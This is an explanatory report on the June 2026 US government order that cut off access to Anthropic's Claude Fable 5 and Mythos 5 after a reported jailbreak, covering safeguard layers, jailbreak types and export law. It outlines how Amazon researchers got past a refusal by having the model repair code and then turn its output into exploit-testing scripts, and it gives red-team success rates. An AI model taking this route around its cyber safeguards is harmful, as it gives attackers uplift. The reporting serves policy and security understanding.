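# When governments may restrict access to frontier AI models, and how developers should handle reported jailbreaks

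## What is a jailbreak, and how can a government cut off access to an AI model?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The strongest write software, do scientific research and work through long tasks with little supervision, and some can find and exploit security flaws in other people's programs. Developers therefore add safeguards meant to stop anyone from using their models for harm. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past those safeguards. Some writers call it a "bypass".

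In June 2026, a report of one jailbreak led the US Commerce Department to order Anthropic, an American AI company, to cut off foreign access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, which was possible only because of how it delivers them.

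### How people reach a model

A model's weights are the very large set of numbers that training produces and that the model uses to turn a request into an answer. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) arranges the ways of sharing a model on a scale, from letting nobody outside the company use it to letting anyone download and change its weights, training data and code.

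Most of the strongest models are towards the closed end. Customers use them through a hosted service, such as a chat website or phone app, or through a programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests. In both cases the model runs on servers operated by the developer or a partner cloud company, and the customer receives only its answers, not a copy of the model. The developer can therefore withdraw the model by stopping the servers from answering, which can be done within hours. Restoring access can be almost as quick. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 on its own services the next day.

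None of this works with an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take the files down, which Bengio and colleagues think stops many casual users, but people who already have copies can keep them, run them and post them elsewhere. The developer also can't roll out a fix to everyone at once, as a company that hosts its own model can, and can only publish a new version and hope that people adopt it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem because the risks cross borders and nobody can reverse a release. Businesses that run an open-weight model on their own machines benefit from this independence, since they keep their data to themselves and no supplier can take the model away.

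How much a government achieves by withdrawing a hosted model depends partly on how soon open-weight models catch up. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the best open-weight model tested, GLM-5.2, performed about as well on cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months before it. For most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. AISI cautions that the result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jump that two closed models made in April 2026. If the pattern holds, a withdrawal delays the spread of the model's abilities by some months.

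### Layers of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with heavy safeguards, and Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure. Both have the same dangerous abilities. In SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, Etay Maor of the security firm Cato Networks described such protections as "speed bumps rather than barricades", because they restrict access to a capability without removing it.

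No single safeguard is reliable, so developers combine several, an approach known as defence in depth. The innermost layer is refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline dangerous requests. This is weak on its own. In one set of tests by Anthropic, 86% of attacks succeeded against a model with no further protection.

The next layer, safety classifiers, brought that figure down to 4.4% in its first generation, in 2025. These classifiers are separate, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they flag as dangerous. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples that it generates from written rules about what the model may and may not do. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the group that the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts most tightly. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers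 work in two stages, according to SC Media. A first check scans the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a request) for signs of misuse, and a second classifier makes the final decision on whatever the first one flags.

Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests and sometimes allow harmful ones, and a developer can choose which mistake is more common. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless, so that only requests that looked very clearly safe got through. It calls these blocked but mostly harmless requests the safety margin. Security professionals noticed at once, and Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, complained that the model rejected anything loosely connected with cybersecurity, even reading a blog post.

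When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user sees a notice and still gets an answer, but from an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, Opus 4.8 still answers blocked cybersecurity requests, while the newer Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with the previous version.

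Access limits control who may use a model with fewer safeguards. In June, Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. By November, any organisation with a beneficial use in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos through a verification programme, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

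Monitoring mostly detects misuse after it has happened. An attacker can spread a harmful task over many requests that each look innocent, and checking each request separately will miss it. Anthropic therefore keeps all traffic on these models, including business customers' traffic, for 30 days and analyses it for patterns of misuse. This means customers give up some privacy. Maor advised companies in regulated industries to check their legal duties before using the models for sensitive work.

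Nearly all of these layers depend on the developer's control of the servers. Refusal training is the exception because it stays in the weights after they are released, but AISI found that people who have the weights can often undo it easily.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour, which may not be harmful. If it only gets the model to do something inside the safety margin, Anthropic classes it as minor. Developers fear universal jailbreaks far more, because they unblock a wide range of harmful behaviours and an attacker can reuse one at every step of an attack.

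The difference between a narrow jailbreak and a universal one is a matter of degree, so any cut-off is a choice. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, counts a jailbreak as universal when it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemistry or cybersecurity (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Real findings can fall in between. When AISI tested Fable 5 before launch, its staff took only a few hours to develop a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days they had extended it to tasks in which the model takes several steps and uses tools, but they did not get the model to carry out a long attack from start to finish. Anthropic described this as progress towards a universal jailbreak.

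The company also said at launch that it is "likely impossible" to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. There are good reasons to believe this. A model accepts any text, so nobody can test every prompt in advance. Classifiers miss some dangerous requests, and unusual prompts can make them miss more. Making the classifiers strict enough to catch every dangerous request would also block a great deal of legitimate work. Some attackers also have a financial incentive to find jailbreaks. Anthropic says it aims instead to make jailbreaks so slow and costly that it can detect attackers before they operate at scale.

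By that measure Fable 5 did well before its release. SC Media reports that members of the public made about 100,000 attempts to jailbreak it, over roughly 1,000 hours, in a bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for the flaws they report). They found no universal jailbreak, but they did find two that worked on particular, simpler tasks. In an internal test, an automated attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks in that test were simple, so the result is limited evidence about real attacks.

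AISI's quick results support the view that every safeguard can fail, although developers have an interest in that view because it makes their own failures look ordinary. But some safeguards can still be much stronger than others. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four leading models and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each. The estimates differed by more than a hundredfold, and every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack for which defences already existed. Fable 5 was one of two models that withstood the attacks, though FAR.AI cautioned that this result covers only the attacks it ran.

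### Two meanings of "vulnerability"

Reports on this subject use "vulnerability" in two senses. In computer security, it means a flaw in ordinary software, such as a browser, that an attacker could exploit. Journalists also use it for a jailbreak, which is a failure of an AI model's safeguards. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* uses both senses within a few lines. It says that the model "identified several software vulnerabilities", meaning flaws in other programs, and then that Anthropic and the government spent two weeks "investigating the vulnerability", meaning the way around Fable 5's safeguards.

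Jailbreaks and software vulnerabilities are easy to confuse in the June case because it involved both. Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak and used it to get Fable 5 to point out vulnerabilities that already existed in software. A reader who confuses the two may wrongly conclude that Fable 5 itself had several security holes, or that it created the flaws it found.

Software vulnerabilities and jailbreaks are also fixed differently. A software maker writes a patch, which closes that particular vulnerability once users install it. An AI developer typically responds to a jailbreak by retraining a classifier to recognise the technique. On a hosted model, the change reaches everyone at once, but a variation on the technique may still work. Anthropic concedes that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

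Governments worry most about these models' ability to find software vulnerabilities, which is also one of their most useful abilities. Much of the work is identical whether someone is looking for flaws to repair them or to break in. For example, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has used successive Claude models through 2026 to find and fix bugs. Its engineer Brian Grinstead told Help Net Security that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the previous version's discovery figures. Trajectory Labs, one of the outside firms that tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch, spent five days getting an older Claude model, protected by an early version of those safeguards, to exploit a Firefox flaw.

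Even a repair can help an attacker, who may study a patch or a public report to find the flaw and then attack machines that haven't been updated. Anthropic tries to decide what to block based on uplift, which is what a model adds to an attacker's abilities beyond the tools the attacker already has. It aims to let Fable 5 find flaws that other widely available models can find, and to block it from finding flaws that no other such model could. It also blocks Fable 5 from automatically writing exploits, the code that turns a flaw into a break-in. The limit on which flaws Fable 5 may find changes whenever a competitor releases a better model. Measuring uplift is also a large part of judging how severe a jailbreak is.

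### What a government can do

The mildest measure is voluntary testing. A developer gives early access to a model to government evaluators, who then report what it can do and how well its safeguards hold. The main testers are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, in the United States and AISI in Britain. The evaluators can embarrass or persuade a company, but they cannot stop a release under a purely voluntary arrangement.

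A government can go further and ask for a staged release, in which the developer gives the model first to a small approved group and only later to the public. Defenders who get the model first can repair some of the software flaws that attackers would otherwise use it to find. Anthropic had already staged the release of the first Mythos model in April 2026, and it planned the wider release of Mythos 5 in consultation with the US government. Such a request has no legal force of its own, but a company that wants good relations with its government may find it hard to refuse.

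A licence requirement is binding, and it reverses the starting point, because the developer may not supply the model to the people or places concerned until the government agrees. The American version belongs to export control, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Three definitions matter here:

- An export, in BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), is chiefly the sending of an item out of the United States in any manner, or the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country (a "deemed export").
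- A licence, as BIS defines it, is the bureau's authorisation for an export, a re-export or another regulated activity.
- A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a specially protected individual such as a refugee, and the term also covers foreign governments and organisations not incorporated or organised to do business in the United States.

BIS can impose such a requirement on a single company by letter. It is less clear whether the rules apply to a hosted model, since the weights stay on the server when a customer abroad sends a request.

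The strongest measure is an order to withdraw a model from everyone, at home and abroad. Such an order can completely cut off access to a hosted model, but with an open-weight model it can only stop the developer from distributing more copies, and those already downloaded remain usable. In practice, a narrower order can also end access for everyone. The June directive was an export control that applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not tell them apart from its other users, so Americans lost access too.

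## What happened when the US government cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

Anthropic had released the two models only three days before the Commerce Department's order of 12 June, but officials had worried for weeks about who could use Mythos. The dates, the main terms of the letters and both sides' public statements are on record. Accounts of private conversations come mostly from unnamed officials and people close to the companies, who contradict one another on some points.

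### From the April preview to the June launch

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, because the model could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks by itself. The first 12 partners were American technology and financial companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), which draws on interviews with more than half a dozen people on various sides of the dispute. After consulting US security agencies, Anthropic added about 40 American software companies.

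Foreign governments and businesses wanted the model too. Some weeks before the June launch, Anthropic gave the administration a list of 111 more organisations, many of them overseas, which the administration approved. According to Washington Post reporting relayed by Herrera and Nolan, Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 others. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Other news reports identified the company as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

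The White House told Axios that it first threatened Anthropic with export controls over the telecom company. A source close to Anthropic said the developer had cut the company off without any such threat (Axios, *They screwed us*, 2026). The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. If that is right, the Amazon report strengthened the case for a measure the NSA already wanted. Anthropic was also in a separate court dispute with the administration over military use of its models.

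It isn't clear how far the government had agreed to the two models' launch on 9 June. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had told officials the date several times and that they did not object. Another person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. An administration official later complained that Anthropic had released the model knowing a jailbreak could happen, a risk the company had disclosed at launch.

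### What the Amazon researchers found

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells access to its models through its cloud service. In the week of the launch, Amazon researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards and wrote a report on a way around them. The fullest public description comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department. Anthropic gave her the report and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic is not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

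In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris explains that the researchers used open-source programs with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems, but the researchers got past the refusal and had the model repair the code. Then, in several manual steps, they turned its output into scripts that test the repairs. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work and denies that it was a bypass.

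Anthropic's own later account is a little less favourable to the company. In it, Anthropic accepts that the method bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. This code may be what Moussouris calls test scripts, since one way to check a fix is to try the attack again.

Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak promptly, according to Herrera and Nolan. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the researchers' findings to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials suggested telling Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger of cyberattacks to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and said that the hacking abilities of all frontier models were a concern, including those from other developers.

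This version comes from two people familiar with Amazon. The company has said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. Reuters cited a single unnamed source for Jassy's role, in a story Arab News ran as *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*. At least five other companies also called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). It is unclear whether Amazon began the tests on its own initiative. A source told Politico that the government had asked the company for feedback on the model, but Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, treats the question as open.

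There is even less evidence about how the government checked what it heard. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that the White House had the NSA examine the findings, and that the agency concluded that someone could remove the safeguards. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave a different emphasis in July, when he told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and came from an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he replied that assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department. In S&P Global's (2026) report of the hearing, Kessler described no CAISI finding from before the order, but said that no other department had formally reviewed the letter and that the law didn't require such a review.

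### The order of 12 June

An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said that a call at 1 pm Eastern Time gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. A source told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had received no earlier warning, which is hard to reconcile with the official's account. In the calls that followed, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was narrow, and Bessent told him that this was a bad decision, according to Politico, as cited by Nolan.

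Both models were still online when the 90 minutes ran out. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received the government's directive, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 pm. Effective immediately, Anthropic needed a licence to supply either model to anyone abroad, or to a foreign national anywhere, including its own employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

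News organisations that obtained Lutnick's letter disagree about whether he gave a reason for the restrictions. According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), he offered no basis beyond citing export control laws. According to a Reuters report carried by Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), he cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Most likely, Lutnick named the kind of risk that the cited laws cover but did not explain why these models posed it. That would fit Anthropic's complaint that it had received no specific details of the concern.

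The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States as well as people abroad, so Anthropic could not comply just by blocking other countries, as it already did with China. To keep serving Americans, it would have had to establish the citizenship or residence status of every US user. An address or payment card does not show this, and a single business account may serve thousands of employees or users. Anthropic instead shut down both models, and users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm. Its other models stayed online.

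### Two accounts of the dispute

Anthropic published its account of events on the evening of Friday 12 June. The next day, David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump and the administration's former AI and crypto "czar", published the administration's account on X. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes both, and unnamed people on each side have since added details.

| Point in dispute | The administration | Anthropic |
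|---|---|---|
| How serious was the jailbreak? | Grave: Sacks wrote that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" | Narrow: it exposed a few minor, previously known software flaws |
| Who supplied the evidence? | A "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides showed the jailbreak | The government itself gave only verbal evidence |
| What did officials ask for? | Fix the flaw or withdraw the model | Take both models down within 90 minutes (unnamed source) |
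| How did Anthropic respond? | Amodei refused | It did not refuse to resolve the issue (unnamed source) |
| Why did it end in export controls? | A reluctant last resort | A misunderstanding |

Sacks said on the record that Amodei refused, and others support part of his claim. An unnamed source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's initial position was that the problem wasn't real and that it would do nothing. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Anthropic's statement of 12 June doesn't mention such a request. The models were still running when the letter arrived, so the company had not agreed to withdraw them by then.

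The claim that Anthropic refused to fix the jailbreak is harder to establish. The only denial comes from an unnamed source close to the company, but Anthropic did retrain a classifier to block the technique, and it announced the result on 30 June. If a proper fix takes days or weeks, Anthropic could have met only one of the two demands, withdrawal, in 90 minutes. Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), published by Representative Liccardo's office, asked whether the department had first given the developer its evidence and a chance to act voluntarily. It also asked when officials had first raised their concerns, and through what channel.

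Anthropic's complaint about verbal evidence is narrower than it sounds, because the company probably knew what the jailbreak technique was. Amazon had already told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and in the same statement Anthropic said it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis of the order. But it did not know why the government thought the technique was dangerous enough to justify removing the model, and the letter didn't explain this either.

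Sacks's claim about a cyber weapon has the least public support, and it does not fit Moussouris's description of the report. Unnamed sources told Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, which would make the case much more serious. But Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos in its talks with the company.

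An administration official told Axios that officials did not see other companies' models as national security threats, because none was as capable as Mythos. This argument depends less on what Amazon found, since the few flaws in the report would matter mainly as a sign that Fable 5's safeguards might not hold back the much stronger abilities behind them. This worry is more reasonable than the one Sacks expressed, but it is about what someone might do later with a better jailbreak.

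### The letters of 26 and 30 June

Tom's Hardware reported that Sacks had written that it was now up to Anthropic to act and that the administration wanted to lift the restriction after a fix. Senior technical staff from Anthropic flew to Washington that weekend and met Commerce Department officials on Monday 15 June. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. Tom Brown, a co-founder and the company's chief compute officer, later met Lutnick and other senior officials, while Amodei kept a low profile to reduce friction, according to unnamed people cited in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

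On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Brown that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put their number at more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply the model to the organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees.

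Everyone else stayed under the original order. The letter changed nothing for Fable 5, and the other requirements were to "remain in effect until further notice", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had assessed the models' "diversion risks", the risk that they would reach people who should not have them. Lutnick credited Anthropic with "significant progress" but did not explain which changes had satisfied the department.

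Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. His letter lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. If the company breaks them, or if circumstances change, the Commerce Department may impose a licence requirement again. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, points out that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the requirement and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. Anthropic therefore still did not know how serious a safeguard failure would have to be for the government to restrict the models again.

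Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on Wednesday 1 July, and to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms soon afterwards. Users had lost access late on 12 June, 19 calendar days earlier. The controls lasted 18 days, from 12 June to 30 June, and five senators used that figure in an August letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026). Spencer Fane writes that the models were offline for 18 days, but that is the length of the controls. The ban on Mythos 5 lasted 14 days for the institutions on the approved list.

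### Anthropic's test of weaker models

When the controls ended, Anthropic published the results of its own tests of whether less capable models could do what Fable 5 did in the Amazon report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same software flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, could also reproduce the single exploit demonstration.

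Haiku is Anthropic's smallest line of models, so its success suggests that the exploit in the report required no unusual ability. If the results are right, this use of Fable 5 gave an attacker very little that cheaper models did not already offer. The test is less informative about the administration's broader worry, because a task that every model can complete does not show how the strongest one would perform on a harder target, or whether the same technique would have worked there. Anthropic answers that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos and gave access only to routine defensive work.

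Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, and it named nobody outside the company who had repeated the comparison. It reviewed the report and the evidence with the government and Amazon, but neither CAISI nor Amazon appears to have publicly confirmed or disputed the comparison. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That judgement is known only through Anthropic's account, and it concerns the safeguards, not what weaker models can do. If Anthropic's account is accurate, CAISI, to which Kessler attributed the government's risk assessments, thought well of the safeguards in place when Lutnick sent the order.

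Outside support for Anthropic came mainly from security professionals. Moussouris had read the report and believed that every capable model could do the same work, but this was an expert opinion, and she did not describe running the models herself. An open letter asking for an end to the controls gathered over 80 signatures from security specialists and executives, some of them senior figures at Adobe and Nvidia. Moussouris said the other signatories had not yet read the report, so the letter shows how strongly defenders objected to losing the models but can't confirm Anthropic's results.

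### What the shutdown cost users, staff and allies

The order withdrew a commercial model that Anthropic described as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Paid plans were due to include Fable 5 at no extra charge until 22 June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*, but subscribers got less than four days of this two-week offer. When the model returned, Anthropic again included it in paid plans for a short time, and later extended the period to 12 July. Some users found the restored model worse. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* describes complaints about blocked questions on basic biology and tighter limits on coding, and Anthropic acknowledged that its new classifier stopped more harmless requests.

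Businesses that had built products on the models had little protection. Spencer Fane notes that service contracts usually compensate customers for short outages and let them leave after very long ones, but a government suspension of two to three weeks falls in between. The government and Anthropic settled the matter privately, and business customers got no notice of the controls and had no say in how they ended.

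The shutdown also affected the organisations that used Mythos 5 to protect their own systems. Defense One's *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order* reported that the administration had been discussing full access to Mythos for its main civilian cyberdefence agency, and that the order was likely to complicate such plans. Senior defence officials still supported the order. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, wrote that some things mattered more than revenue and a company's valuation before a share sale. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that the administration might not be acting on security grounds alone, since it had loosened other export controls and was openly hostile to Anthropic.

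For two weeks the order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's most capable models. Rozenshtein observed that such a rule could exclude some of the researchers best able to repair the safeguards, and would eventually make it harder for American developers to recruit abroad. The 26 June exemption removed the immediate problem.

Allied governments and companies waited longer than American institutions to regain access. About 200 firms had been using Mythos through Anthropic's programme for defenders in early June, but the list Lutnick approved on 26 June included only American organisations. On 30 June, after the controls had ended, Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its other partners at home and abroad. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the United Kingdom had been using Fable 5 before access was cut off. In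 France, the former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Several European politicians concluded that their countries needed their own AI systems.

The senators who wrote in August feared that customers would turn to Chinese models, which are cheap and which US officials cannot switch off. They mentioned that shares in one Chinese AI developer, which is on a US trade blacklist, roughly doubled after the order. That is weak evidence that customers moved, because a share price reflects what investors expect and can rise for other reasons.

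## Does US export law cover access to a hosted AI model?

Export law probably does not cover access to a hosted model in the way the June directive assumed, although no court has ruled on it. The law gives the Commerce Department fairly clear power over a model's weights, and perhaps over some of its answers, such as working attack code. Its power over the use of a model on an American server is much more doubtful. For years BIS told companies that letting customers use software in the cloud was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access. In June, Lutnick acted as if BIS already had that power.

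### The is-informed letter

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, in which BIS tells one company that it now needs a licence for a specified export. The letter takes effect immediately, without public comment, and the government does not publish it. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, often as a first step towards a public rule. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that Nvidia received one in 2025.

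Those earlier letters concerned physical products going to a known country or customer. Lutnick's letter named two models but no customer, and it covered every foreign person. It had no end date, and HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the requirement was to last until BIS sent another letter.

BIS can send such a letter quickly because it doesn't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, according to Kessler's testimony, reported by S&P Global. But BIS can only use the letter to exercise a power that a statute or regulation already gives it. Lutnick cited a statute and a regulation.

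### Interim controls on emerging technology

The statute was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers "emerging and foundational" technologies that are essential to national security. Under the text reproduced by FindLaw, the government must first identify these technologies through a regular process involving several departments. Officials must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, whether controls would hold back American work on it, and whether they would limit its spread. They must also allow a period for public comment. The Commerce Secretary then controls exports of "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and may use interim controls, such as informing a person that they need a licence.

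Congress therefore plainly allowed the Secretary to use a letter, but the identification process comes first. There is no public sign that the government had put Fable 5, Mythos 5 or frontier models in general through that process, and both models were only three days old. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, House members asked whether the department had completed the process and, if not, why it thought it could skip it.

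Under the provision's wording, interim and permanent controls both apply to technology that the government has already identified. The more natural reading is therefore that an interim control fills the gap between identifying a technology and publishing a regulation on it. The department could answer that a control is hardly "interim" if it has to wait for months of consultation. This is a fair point about the provision's purpose, but it is hard to reconcile with the wording.

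Lutnick also had to treat a model as "technology", which the Act defines as information necessary for developing, producing or using another product, software or technology. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Lutnick also did not identify the items these two models were supposedly necessary for.

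### Diversion to military intelligence

The regulation, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, is easier for the government to use. It applies to any item "subject to the EAR", which covers nearly everything in the United States, whether or not BIS has put it on a control list. BIS may tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" because there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence in certain countries will get the item. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, along with two further groups of countries. Its list of military-intelligence users also includes agencies in Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria.

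A rule about these countries can also restrict exports to other places. Items sold to an acceptable customer can be diverted to an unacceptable one, so BIS may reasonably require licences for countries through which this tends to happen. The rule also covers the listed countries' military-intelligence users "wherever located". Such a user can open an account from anywhere, and Anthropic had no reliable way of checking nationality. If officials were right to think that Fable 5's safeguards were weak, any foreign account might have given such a user access to the model's hacking abilities.

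But the same argument would apply to almost any online service, because such services have foreign customers they can't identify with certainty, and a foreign agent can borrow an American's account. If the mere possibility of diversion were enough, the word "specific" would exclude nothing. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the citation odd because the rule concerns a defined set of countries, while the order covered all foreign nationals. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but says using this ground for a worldwide licence requirement "is without precedent".

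The definitions are narrow too. A military-intelligence user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed forces or national guard, so the rule does not cover criminal hackers, and a different section covers civilian spy agencies. BIS can instead rely on a military-intelligence use, which means work on weapons and other listed military items in support of such an organisation. Lutnick did not say which uses he had in mind.

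The rule is also poorly suited to ordinary customers. BIS reviews licence applications under it with a presumption of denial, so an application from Anthropic to serve a Canadian hospital would have faced a standard meant for Russian military intelligence. Lutnick could have defended a narrower order much more easily, such as one covering countries with a record of diversion or customers with suspected military links.

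### What did Anthropic export?

Both provisions apply only to an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country. The order therefore depends on whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreign customer uses a hosted model. The answer differs for the weights, the use of the running model and the model's outputs.

Rozenshtein calls a model's weights the cleanest fit for export controls because they are the technology itself. Sending them to a computer abroad would be an ordinary export, and showing them to a foreign engineer in California would probably be a deemed export. But customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, so a control on the weights alone would have affected almost nobody except some of Anthropic's foreign employees.

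The law treats a deemed export as going to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Normally an employer needs a licence to show technology to a Canadian engineer only if it would need one to send the same technology to Canada. Lutnick required a licence for every country, so the person's country no longer affected whether an employer needed one.

Use of a hosted model is harder to classify as an export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Release*, this happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology or source code, or when someone conveys it to them in speech or writing. Asking Fable 5 a question does not reveal its weights, architecture or source code. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS explained when it revised its definitions in 2016 that "potential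 access" to technology is not a release.

Sending an item out of the country "in any manner" is an export, so the government does not need to show a deemed export when the customer is abroad. But a hosted model stays on its server, and only its answers are sent to the customer.

BIS had already considered similar questions in three advisory opinions, which Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes:

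- In 2009 it advised that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter when a customer uses that power to produce data and then exports it.
- In 2011 it advised that a cloud provider does not need deemed-export licences for foreign IT staff who can see customers' controlled data on its network.
- In 2014 it advised that letting customers use software in the cloud is not an export of the software, provided they do not download it.

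The 2014 opinion is the closest match to the facts of June, because a Fable 5 customer also runs software on somebody else's computer and receives only the results. According to Latham & Watkins, the opinion let the online software industry grow quickly without having to treat every customer interaction as a possible export.

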